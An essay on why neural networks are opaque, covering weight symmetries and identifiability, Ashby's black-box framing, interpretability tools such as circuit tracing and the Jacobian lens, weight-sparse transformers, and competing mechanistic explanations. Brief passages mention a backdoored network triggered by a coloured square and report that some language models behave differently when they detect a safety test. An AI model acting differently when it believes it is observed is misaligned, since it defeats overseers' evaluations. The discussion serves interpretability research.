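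Companies have a reason to refuse auditors more than minimal access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, given enough resources. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's servers, but not copy the weights. They warn that even some intermediate results, such as weights multiplied by activations, might let someone reconstruct the weights. For certain networks, the ordinary outputs alone contain enough information to do this.

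### One layer, 3.7 billion settings

A network's behaviour can never completely determine its weights, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a layer of ten units that use the tanh function, for example, the units can be listed in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, as long as each keeps its own connections. The signs of a unit's constant and of all the weights leading into it can also be reversed. This reverses the sign of the unit's activation, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and reversing the weights leading out of the unit cancels the change. Each of the ten units can be reversed or left alone, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

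The layer has 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200 equivalent settings. A layer of *n* units has *n*! × 2ⁿ. Adding a second layer of ten raises the number to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), if two tanh networks compute the same function and their weights meet a few conditions, which nearly all weights do, then the networks have the same architecture and their weights differ only by reordering and sign flips.

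Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero, allow rescaling but not sign flips. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for each unit, in addition to the *n*! orders. Because the factor can be any positive number, infinitely many settings are equivalent.

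*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) describes whole networks by quantities that stay the same under rescaling, much as the product of two numbers stays the same when one is doubled and the other halved.

The number of equivalent settings does not explain why people find a network hard to follow. The tanh layer's 3.7 billion equivalent settings differ from one another about as much as the 24 ways of naming four internal states do, and anyone who understood one setting could translate it into the others.

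### When behaviour fixes the weights

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that a network's outputs often contain the information needed to work out its weights. Many researchers had assumed that nobody could do this, because each output depends on so many weights at once.

The reason is that ReLU units switch on and off. If a network has two inputs and one output, we can picture the output as the height of a landscape above a flat map. The landscape consists of flat, sloping pieces that meet at creases, and along each crease some unit switches between zero and a positive value. If a unit in the first layer has weights of 0.5 and −1 and no constant term, it switches along the straight line where the second input is half the first. The crease of a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses an earlier unit's crease, and the size of the bend depends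 on the weight between the two units.

The theorem is about networks in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. It has two main conditions:

- Every crease is visible, meaning that the landscape really does change slope wherever a unit switches.
- If two units are connected, their creases cross somewhere.

Under these conditions, the creases determine the number of layers and units. They also determine the weights and constants of all hidden layers (those between input and output), up to reordering and rescaling of the units. There are exceptions, but weights picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

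Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, read this result more narrowly, as ruling out other solutions only among networks that meet similar conditions and leaving some signs in the last hidden layer undecided. Their own theorem covers every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each such architecture has some weight settings whose function no other setting of that architecture produces, again up to reordering and rescaling. Any small enough change to one of these settings gives another with the same property.

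A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has thirteen weights, counting the constants, with nine leading into the hidden units and four into the output. Subtracting one for each hidden unit leaves ten independent ways the function can vary.

Despite the title, the theorem does not imply that most *trained* networks have identifiable weights. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has only negative weights and a negative constant. The first layer never outputs a negative number, so this unit always outputs zero, and changing one of its weights from −1 to −2 changes none of the network's outputs. That unit could be deleted, but Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks in which every unit is needed and which still have equivalents that reordering and rescaling cannot produce. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that create such equivalents.

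These theorems also assume that someone knows the function's output for every possible input, whereas a protocol is finite. Stock and Gribonval give conditions under which a finite set of inputs is enough, but only to distinguish a network's weights from nearby settings.

The theorems are also consistent with Ashby's claim that the covered wheel and the covered circuit are indistinguishable, because they apply only if the observer already knows that the box contains a ReLU network. A programmer could produce the same outputs with a long list of "if" statements, and no query would reveal which was inside. Moore's theorem likewise depends on knowledge from outside the protocol, since the experimenter has to know an upper limit on the number of states.

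### All the weights and no explanation

An observer who recovers every weight of a network from its behaviour can predict its output for any input, which is complete success by Ashby's standard. But the observer now has only the weights, which the auditor had from the start, and the auditor may not understand the network either.

A very small network shows what can be missing even when every part is readable. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and no constants. The first unit has weights of 4 and −4, and the second has −0.2 and 0.2. The output is 0.25 times the first activation plus 5 times the second.

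For inputs of 7 and 3, the first unit computes 28 − 12 = 16, and the second computes −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, which becomes 0. The output is 0.25 × 16 = 4. For inputs of 3 and 7, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.8, so the output is 5 × 0.8 = 4 again.

A person can work through these steps by hand for any number of inputs without noticing that the network computes the distance between two numbers. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, would call "it computes the distance" a functional interpretation, because it makes sense of the whole function from input to output. A mechanistic interpretation explains how the operations inside produce the result. Here, the first unit handles inputs where the first number is larger, and the second unit handles inputs where the second is larger. Both interpretations rely on the idea of distance, which the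 observer has to supply.

A defender of Ashby's concept can reply that an observer's ideas and computing power are part of the observer. Ashby moved toward this view when he advised observers of very large systems to look for partial knowledge that is complete in itself. For the small network, "distance" provides such knowledge. It lets the observer treat 7 and 3, 3 and 7, and 104 and 100 as the same case and still predict every output. A network's weights determine whether it allows a simplification like this, but finding it depends on how much observers can calculate and which ideas they try.

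Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, partly support this response. They argue that deep networks used as models of the brain are not intrinsically black boxes, but are opaque to cognitive scientists who have the wrong theory, or none. Scientists who follow the dominant theory ask which group of units carries out which step of a computation and what the network represents, and these questions seem to have no answers. Faries and Raja recommend using the concept of information from ecological psychology instead. If they are right, the same weights would become clear to a scientist with better concepts. But they need to show this on actual networks, and until then a missing theory is only one possible explanation of the opacity.

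Widening the definition of the observer in this way could make the relational view impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that someone who fails to understand a network lacks the right concept. One can avoid this problem for computing power by stating how many steps and how much memory the observer has. For concepts, one would have to name the concept beforehand and say what it will enable the observer to do. For example, an observer who learns about distance should be able to give the small network's output for 100 and 97 without calculating either activation.

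The alternative is to concede that Ashby's concept does not cover these cases. His theory describes what an observer can establish from a record, and the maker of the tangled circuit and someone with all the weights have already established all of that. This concession stays closer to what Ashby wrote, since he gave his experimenter levers and dials but no measure of skill at re-coding. But it leaves out developers' failure to understand networks they can read, which is much of what people now mean by the black box problem. Describing that failure would then require something like Humphreys's agent.

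Computing power seems a fair addition to Ashby's observer, because re-coding a protocol takes work. But Ashby did not explain why one person sees "distance" in a table of numbers and another does not, so it seems more honest to admit that gap than to extend his observer to include concepts.

### Different things to be ignorant of

An observer who has all the weights can still lack several kinds of knowledge. Creel (2020), as summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Even someone who fully understood the shelter network's weights could not detect some faults from the copy on the company's disk. The program around the network might mix up the colour channels, so that a blue square triggers the backdoor instead of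 a yellow one. Or a faulty memory chip in one shelter's computer might change a weight whenever the chip gets warm.

Boge distinguishes two further kinds of ignorance, one about how a network learns and the other about what it learns. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws a similar distinction. A network is inference-opaque if human experts inspecting it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from its training data. Søgaard reports Boge's claim that opacity about what a system has learned occurs only in deep networks. He notes that inference-opacity cannot be quite the same thing, because researchers commonly attribute it to other learning methods too.

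He then asks which properties of deep networks are enough to cause each kind, and proposes testing this by adding a single property to a model that everybody finds easy to understand and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Working with continuous numbers does not make a model opaque, because people can easily follow a rule about anyone taller than six feet and older than fifteen. Nonlinearity does not either, since a ReLU resembles a simple tax system in which people pay nothing on income up to a threshold and a fixed rate on income above it.

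Søgaard thinks size does make a model inference-opaque. His example is Naive Bayes, a simple method that can classify film reviews by adding up a weight for each word. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, a reader can see why it counts as positive. A longer review can have more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. But in this example the reader struggles because the *review* is long. Explaining the verdict on a six-word review takes only a handful of weights, even if the model has a million others. The number of parts that affect a single output may therefore matter more than the total number of parts, and in a deep network a great many can affect it. Søgaard could answer that his definition concerns why the model behaves as it does "in general", which would make the other weights relevant too.

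Size does not make a model training-opaque. However many weights a Naive Bayes model of reviews has, anyone can check the weight for a word by counting how often that word occurs in positive and negative reviews. Deep networks are different because the effect of a training example depends on the network's state when the example arrives. If two identical untrained networks receive the same examples in a different order, the examples that influence one will differ from those that influence the other.

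Like Rudin, Søgaard relies on the limits of human observers' memory. He looks for the source of opacity in the network, but the source he finds makes the network opaque *to people*, which is compatible with the relational view.

### Opacity in learning

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* deals with the developer's side of the problem. It defines learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the patterns in those changes. It compares training to complex systems in nature. The weights correspond to the system's state, the training program to the law that governs how the state changes, and the training data to the environment. The paper attributes learning opacity to three features of training: sensitivity to the initial weights, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback.

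A single weight can illustrate the first of these. Suppose a training program adds (*w* − *w*³)/2 to the weight *w* at each step. A weight that starts at 0.01 goes to 0.015 and keeps rising towards 1. A weight that starts at −0.01 falls towards −1, so an initial difference of 0.02 grows to almost 2.

Such sensitivity is a serious obstacle for weather forecasters, who know today's weather only approximately, but a developer can log the exact initial weights, the data and their order. If the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly, the developer can rerun the training and get the same network. In Ashby's terms, the developer has a complete protocol of a machine whose state determines its next state. The developer still lacks a short account of why training went the way it did, so training is another very large box, with the finished network as its last state. Sensitivity alone does not make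 training opaque, since anyone can see that the single weight ends up with the sign it started with. In a real network, millions of weights affect one another's changes, and there may be no such summary.

Some of the sensitivity may also come from how the network is written down. If *w* leads into a tanh unit with no constant, and the unit's outgoing weight has also changed sign, the results at 1 and −1 are the same network written in two ways. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* notes that networks trained on the same data from different starting points have very different weights but compute similar functions. Recent work suggests that their weights may also be close once the units are listed in a matching order.

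*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* concludes that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing them would fundamentally change how networks learn. But it may be possible to reduce the opacity without removing its sources. One of the paper's examples of sensitivity is a ball on the ridge of a roof. An observer may be unable to predict which side it will roll down, but can easily understand why it rolls.

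## Evidence: changing the observer and changing the system

People understand why a ball rolls off a roof partly because a roof is simple and partly because they know about gravity. To separate the two, one can change either the observer or the system while keeping the other the same. Researchers have done both, though usually for other reasons.

### A known chip and the methods of neuroscience

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely, with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about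 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording could therefore observe everything in the chip and change any part of it.

They ran the openings of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In one experiment they jammed each transistor in turn in its "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from drawing it, jamming any one of 1,565 made no difference, and jamming any one of 186 stopped exactly one game. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and none is specific to any game, although a neuroscientist who read these results as if they came from a brain might conclude that some are specialised for Donkey Kong.

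The other methods also found patterns that were real but not very informative. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although their work had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

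A student of electrical engineering can give a far better account with far less data. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, and stores the result. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not "given the approaches they are currently taking". They suggest that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that such chips contain adders could have searched for one. They didn't carry out this search, but it would be a fair test of whether a missing concept made the chip opaque, because the concept can be named in advance and an adder has a definite job.

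The researchers applied the methods themselves and judged the results against what engineers already knew, rather than comparing two groups of people. They used the methods in a fairly simple way, and only while the chip was running games. They point out that removing transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. Still, they showed that a system can remain opaque to an observer who has complete access but the wrong methods, while others understand it. This may not carry over to neural networks, because the chip had a short explanation to find, having been designed in modules by a small team, and a trained network may not have one.

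### New tools for the same language model

A language model is a network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Anthropic develops the Claude models and has always been able to read their weights. When its researchers invent a new tool for studying a finished model, they change neither the model nor their access to it.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a much larger set of artificial units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of some of the model's layers while keeping most features inactive. The few features that are active for a given token often correspond to something a person can name.

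When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features respond to the approximate size of the two numbers and favour answers in the right range. Others respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favour answers that end in 5. Together they lead to 95. Almost no feature represents the whole answer until the last layers.

The features account for only part of what a model does. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the researchers used 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token. When these features replaced the original layers, the model predicted the same next token as before on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text.

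For a single prompt, the researchers can make the two models agree exactly by adding back whatever the features missed. Because these corrections guarantee agreement, it is not evidence that the explanation is right, so they measure how much of the influence on the output passes through features rather than through the corrections. For one prompt they present as representative, the result was 0.80 on a lenient scale from 0 to 1 and 0.61 on a stricter one. The full diagram of influences can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing about nine-tenths of its features and other elements makes it readable but reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point, without explaining why it draws on them.

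Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here. A replacement that disagrees with the original on half the test prompts may get its answers in a different way even when the two models agree. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their explanations on the original model. If a diagram indicated that one feature strengthens another, they suppressed the first and checked whether the second became weaker. The predicted and actual strengths of such effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the diagrams ranked the effects in exactly the right order. The replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over the following layers.

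In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words. To build it, they calculated how a small change in each activation would affect what the model is likely to write next or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, because the effect in any one prompt also depends on what the model is doing there. This gives one table of averages for each layer.

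Suppose a layer has only two activations and the model's vocabulary has only three words. On average, raising the first activation by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider" and 1 to the score for "web". Raising the second by 1 adds 1 to "web" and 2 to "ant". If the activations are 3 and 1, "spider" scores 6, "web" scores 4 and "ant" scores 2, so "spider" comes first in the list. Apart from some rescaling, the real lens works the same way, with thousands of activations and the model's full vocabulary.

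For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the activations corresponding to "spider" for the part corresponding to "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They made similar swaps on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to fit the new word in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

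An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the middle layers, as if their activations were already in the format of the last layer. In the earlier layers, it often gives unreadable lists where the Jacobian lens gives meaningful words. Both tools start from the same activations, and anyone with the weights can calculate the tables that the Jacobian lens needs. In Ashby's terms, the researchers found a better way to re-code a protocol they already had, which makes this a very clear case of a change in the observer and not in the system.

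The lens also has a narrow range. Its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it covers only words that are single tokens. The part of the activations it picks out accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variation. That part matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the same language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model named Victor Hugo instead, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the part the lens picks out.

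Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. During one safety evaluation, the lens showed words such as "fake", and removing them brought out harmful behaviour. The observer's test is part of the model's input, so it can change the behaviour being observed.

Both tools gave people knowledge of models whose weights had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that opacity depends on the system alone. The evidence is limited because researchers at the company that makes the models developed the tools and judged most of the explanations. A defender of the non-relational view can also point to everything the tools leave unexplained. Better tools may explain it, but these results don't guarantee that.

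### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also keep their tools much the same and make the network easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight is equivalent to no connection, so each unit was connected to only a few others.

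Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks. In one, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a search program removed as many units as it could while the rest of the network still did the task well. It removed a unit by freezing its activation at its average value. They measured the size of what remained, called a circuit, by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted Python code about equally well.

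The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the quoted text. That value determines which closing mark the model writes.

In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The circuit measured how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model write one bracket where two were needed. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is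 better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of a circuit's successes.

The same researchers applied the same search program to both kinds of network, so the sixteenfold difference in circuit size must come from the networks, but counting connections may exaggerate it. Suppose a circuit has ten units that feed into ten others. In a dense network, nearly all of the 100 possible connections have some weight, however small, and all of them count towards the circuit's size. A sparse network might have only ten. The search program removed whole units rather than single connections, so it could not discard the unimportant connections between the units it kept in the dense network.

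*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides a check that does not depend on circuit size, by examining single weights in Gao and colleagues' coding model and several others. It reports that people could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time in these models, but not in dense ones. In a dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each, so it may have no single meaning.

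Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. Interpreting a circuit by hand took about a day, and they did this for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

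They also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one, training the sparse model together with translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. This result is preliminary, but it shows that the two kinds of experiment can overlap, because a network that is easier to understand can help researchers understand another.

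### Seeing a model and using it

Gao and colleagues counted connections and interpreted the circuits themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), tested how well other people could use a model. They changed the system by varying the number of facts the model used, and they changed the observer's access by varying whether people could see how it calculated its predictions. For example, a model that estimates the price of a flat might use two facts about the flat or eight, and a buyer might see the formula or only the price.

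They argued that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly, but can change things that may influence it, including the user interface, and then measure what people are able to do. In this study they measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far people's own estimates departed from it, and whether they noticed its errors.

People predicted the model's output best when it used few facts and they could see its workings. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, apparently because they had too much information. The models were simple enough to write out as a formula, so the results are weak evidence of how experts would cope with a deep network.

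### Many explanations of one small network

People who search for a network's mechanism usually assume that it has only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

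There are several ways to calculate this rule. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These methods give the same results but use different intermediate steps. A mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify the steps that a network actually uses and the units that carry them out.

Researchers commonly find a circuit that does the task without the rest of the network, then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that made no mistakes. They found 45,543 consistent ways to interpret the units of these circuits as logical steps, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Other researchers start with a proposed set of steps and look for units that match it. They test a match by altering activations and checking that the output changes as it should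 if the proposal is right. Méloux and colleagues tried only two proposals and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

A simpler, hypothetical network shows how this can happen. It has four hidden units:

- Unit 1 adds the two inputs.
- Unit 2 adds the inputs and subtracts 1.
- Unit 3 subtracts the second input from the first.
- Unit 4 subtracts the first input from the second.

Each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The output is half of unit 1, minus unit 2, plus half of unit 3 and half of unit 4.

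| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count any output above 0.25 as a 1, a researcher who tests units 1 and 2 alone, and then units 3 and 4 alone, will find that both circuits give the right answer every time. Units 1 and 2 carry out "at least one, but not both", contributing 0.5 if exactly one input is 1 and nothing otherwise. Units 3 and 4 carry out "one without the other".

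The right label for unit 1 is also unclear. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts everything above 0.5 as "on" will say it detects at least one 1, while a researcher who sets the threshold at 1.5 will say it detects two 1s. Both labels are consistent with the network's output, because units 3 and 4 are enough to determine that output.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks for which they found none. No network had exactly one interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but could not search the rest of the network. They admit that the problem might be less serious in large language models, though someone would have to show why.

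The observer's lack of knowledge does not explain these results. Méloux and colleagues had every weight of the small network and enough computing power to test every circuit. A more powerful observer using the same criteria would find the same explanations, and probably more, because the method did not count interpretations that spread one logical step over several units. The explanations can also involve different logical steps, so they are not merely the same network with its units reordered.

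The number of explanations depends partly on the network. When the researchers trained networks to compute several rules at once, the number of explanations fell as they added rules, up to four. They had expected this because a network that computes more rules has fewer spare units. In the hypothetical network, either pair of units is spare.

But the criteria contribute too, because they let a researcher ignore whatever lies outside the chosen circuit. If someone disables units 1 and 2, the hypothetical network still gives the right answer for all four inputs. An explanation that mentions only those two units cannot account for this. When Gao and colleagues disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task became much worse. Neither pair of units in the hypothetical network would pass that test. The hypothetical network calculates the rule in both ways and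 adds the results, so each explanation is incomplete, and the two conflict only if each is presented as complete.

Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest requiring an explanation to cover the whole network or to justify leaving parts out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. It is unknown whether stricter criteria would do so in a large network, and more than one explanation may remain even then, as with the two correct diagrams of Ashby's box with two dials.

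They also consider that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. Someone who only wants to predict the hypothetical network's output can treat its two explanations the same way. But an engineer who needs to know whether the network will keep working if unit 1 fails can't just pick the more convenient explanation, because she has to know about the other pair of units.

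## Extrinsic and intrinsic opacity tested on hard cases

The Jacobian lens gave researchers a better view of a finished model, while sparse training gave them a model that was easier to read. Whenever someone fails to understand a system, we can ask whether changing only the observer would remove the opacity, and whether changing only the system would. We can use the answers to test the usual division between extrinsic opacity, which comes from circumstances outside a system, and intrinsic opacity, which remains when a trained observer has full access.

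Writers usually base this division on Burrell's three sources of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a blog post about her paper, proposes a remedy for each. Companies keep systems secret to protect a valuable product or to stop people from gaming it. Google has both reasons for hiding exactly how it ranks web pages. Changes to the law could end such secrecy, and schools could reduce technical illiteracy by teaching children to program. Neither remedy would help with scale and complexity, which the post calls "intrinsic opacity". People cannot learn to think like a machine-learning algorithm, "at least not yet", so someone would have to redesign the system. On this account, changing the observer's situation can remedy extrinsic opacity, while intrinsic opacity requires a change to the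 system.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* instead separates opacity "in practice" from opacity "in principle". A network with too many weights for anyone to inspect is opaque in practice, although Burrell would classify this as opacity from scale. A system that rewrites its own program while it operates is opaque in principle, because nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. A complete log of the changes would remove that uncertainty, so "in principle" seems too strong. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, uses "external" and "internal" for a different distinction. Her external problem is how to validate a scientific model against the world, and her internal problem is how transparent the model itself has to be.

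Both questions need a limit, or the answer would always be yes. A replacement system must do the same job as the original, since otherwise we could always choose one simple enough to understand. The changed observer must be one that somebody could actually train or equip.

### A secret rule and a published program

A letting agency gives applicants 2 points for a steady job, 1 point for a reference and −3 points for unpaid rent. It accepts anyone with at least 2 points and keeps the rule secret. This opacity is clearly extrinsic, because refused applicants would understand their refusals at once if the agency published the rule. Simplifying the rule would not help them if it stayed secret.

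Even here, an outsider could learn a good deal. With three yes-or-no facts, there are only eight kinds of applicant. A journalist who sent in one application of each kind would find that the agency accepts everyone with a steady job and no unpaid rent. She would never discover the point for a reference, because it never changes a decision. Applicants don't need to know about that point to learn how to get accepted, but a lawyer who wants to know what the agency takes into account has to see the rule.

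Suppose a tax office publishes the program that calculates people's tax, and a citizen who has never programmed tries to read it. A programming course would help, and so would a version in plainer language, so the answer to both questions is yes. It is harder to say where illiteracy ends. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that large teams often build programs from older pieces of code and connect them to many other programs, which makes the result difficult even for experts to understand. A short course may be enough to understand a hundred lines, while a million lines may take ten years of work. At some point people stop calling the reader untrained and start calling the program complex, but they could put that point almost anywhere. The definition of intrinsic opacity refers to "a trained observer" without specifying how much training counts, so anyone who applies it has to decide.

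### A decision tree with a million nodes

Most lists of interpretable models include decision trees. In a survey that Facchini and Termine quote, transparent models are ones that can be "simulated or thought about strictly by a human". Suppose a bank uses a tree in which every applicant answers 19 yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to a different branch. The tree has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 nodes, of which 2¹⁹ = 524,288 are end points containing a verdict.

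An applicant can follow the 19 answers that led to one refusal. A regulator who wants to know whether birthplace ever changes the verdict has to compare end points, and just reading them at ten seconds each would take her about two months without a break. A computer could make the comparison in moments, so a better-equipped observer would have no difficulty answering the question.

She may also want a short statement of the whole rule, but whether one exists depends on the verdicts. Suppose the bank accepts applicants who answered "yes" to an odd number of questions. Changing any one answer reverses the verdict, so every path has to include all 19 questions, and no smaller tree of this kind gives the same verdicts. But the rule about odd numbers describes the tree completely, so a regulator who hears it can understand the whole tree without reading its million nodes.

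Suppose instead that someone filled the tree's 524,288 end points by tossing a coin for each one. The tosses could produce 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ different trees, but a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, can take only 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Whatever language people choose, each page can describe at most one tree, so almost none of these trees has an exact description that fits on a page. If a tree has no such description, no amount of training would enable the regulator to write one, and any replacement that gave the same verdicts would lack one too.

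It is a little odd to say that she lacks knowledge of a short rule that does not exist. She may spend years looking for one unless someone tells her about the coin, in which case she knows why she cannot find it. The two trees are the same size and type, so neither property explains why only one of them has a simple description.

### A network with published weights

When a company publishes the weights of a deep network, any trained person can inspect them. Some extrinsic opacity may remain, because the company can still keep the training data secret. Facchini and Termine describe two other obstacles, which secrecy does not cause. If a system learns from an open environment such as the web, determining afterwards which data influenced it is practically impossible. And the procedures that prepare data for a deep network often change its format so much that people can't make sense of it, and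 the original usually can't be recovered.

Speed can also be an obstacle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* points out that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Reviewers could get further if developers waited, even though waiting would change neither the network nor the reviewers' skill.

Burrell attributes the remaining kind of opacity to scale and complexity. Greif cites her observation that mathematical optimisation and human interpretability are at cross purposes in machine learning. Training reduces a network's errors without favouring parts that people have words for. *What's happening inside the black box* calls this a fundamental mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world. That is probably too strong, since the Jacobian lens did find a recognisable "spider" in the middle of a calculation.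 The new tools and the sparse networks each removed some of the opacity, so the answer to both questions is "partly". Calling the rest intrinsic therefore doesn't settle whether to improve the tools or redesign the network.

### A program that someone scrambled

The winning entry in a 1998 contest for unreadable programs translated text into Morse code. It is about a dozen lines long, but even an experienced programmer would struggle to see what it does. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues reproduce it in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) as an example of obfuscation, making a program unintelligible without changing what it does. They joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers have to work hard to avoid it.

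Barak and colleagues asked whether someone could obfuscate programs perfectly, so that a person who has the full text of the scrambled program would learn no more than a person who can only send it inputs and see the outputs. They call such a program a "virtual black box". The word "virtual" fits because the observer has full access to the program but could learn only what a black box would reveal.

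Their definition compares two observers of a program *C*. Observer *A* has the text of the scrambled version, *O*(*C*). Observer *S* knows the program's length and can query it, but never sees the text. Each gives a yes-or-no answer to some question about the program, with 1 for "yes". For every *A* there must be an *S* such that

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᶜ = 1]| ≤ α(|*C*|).

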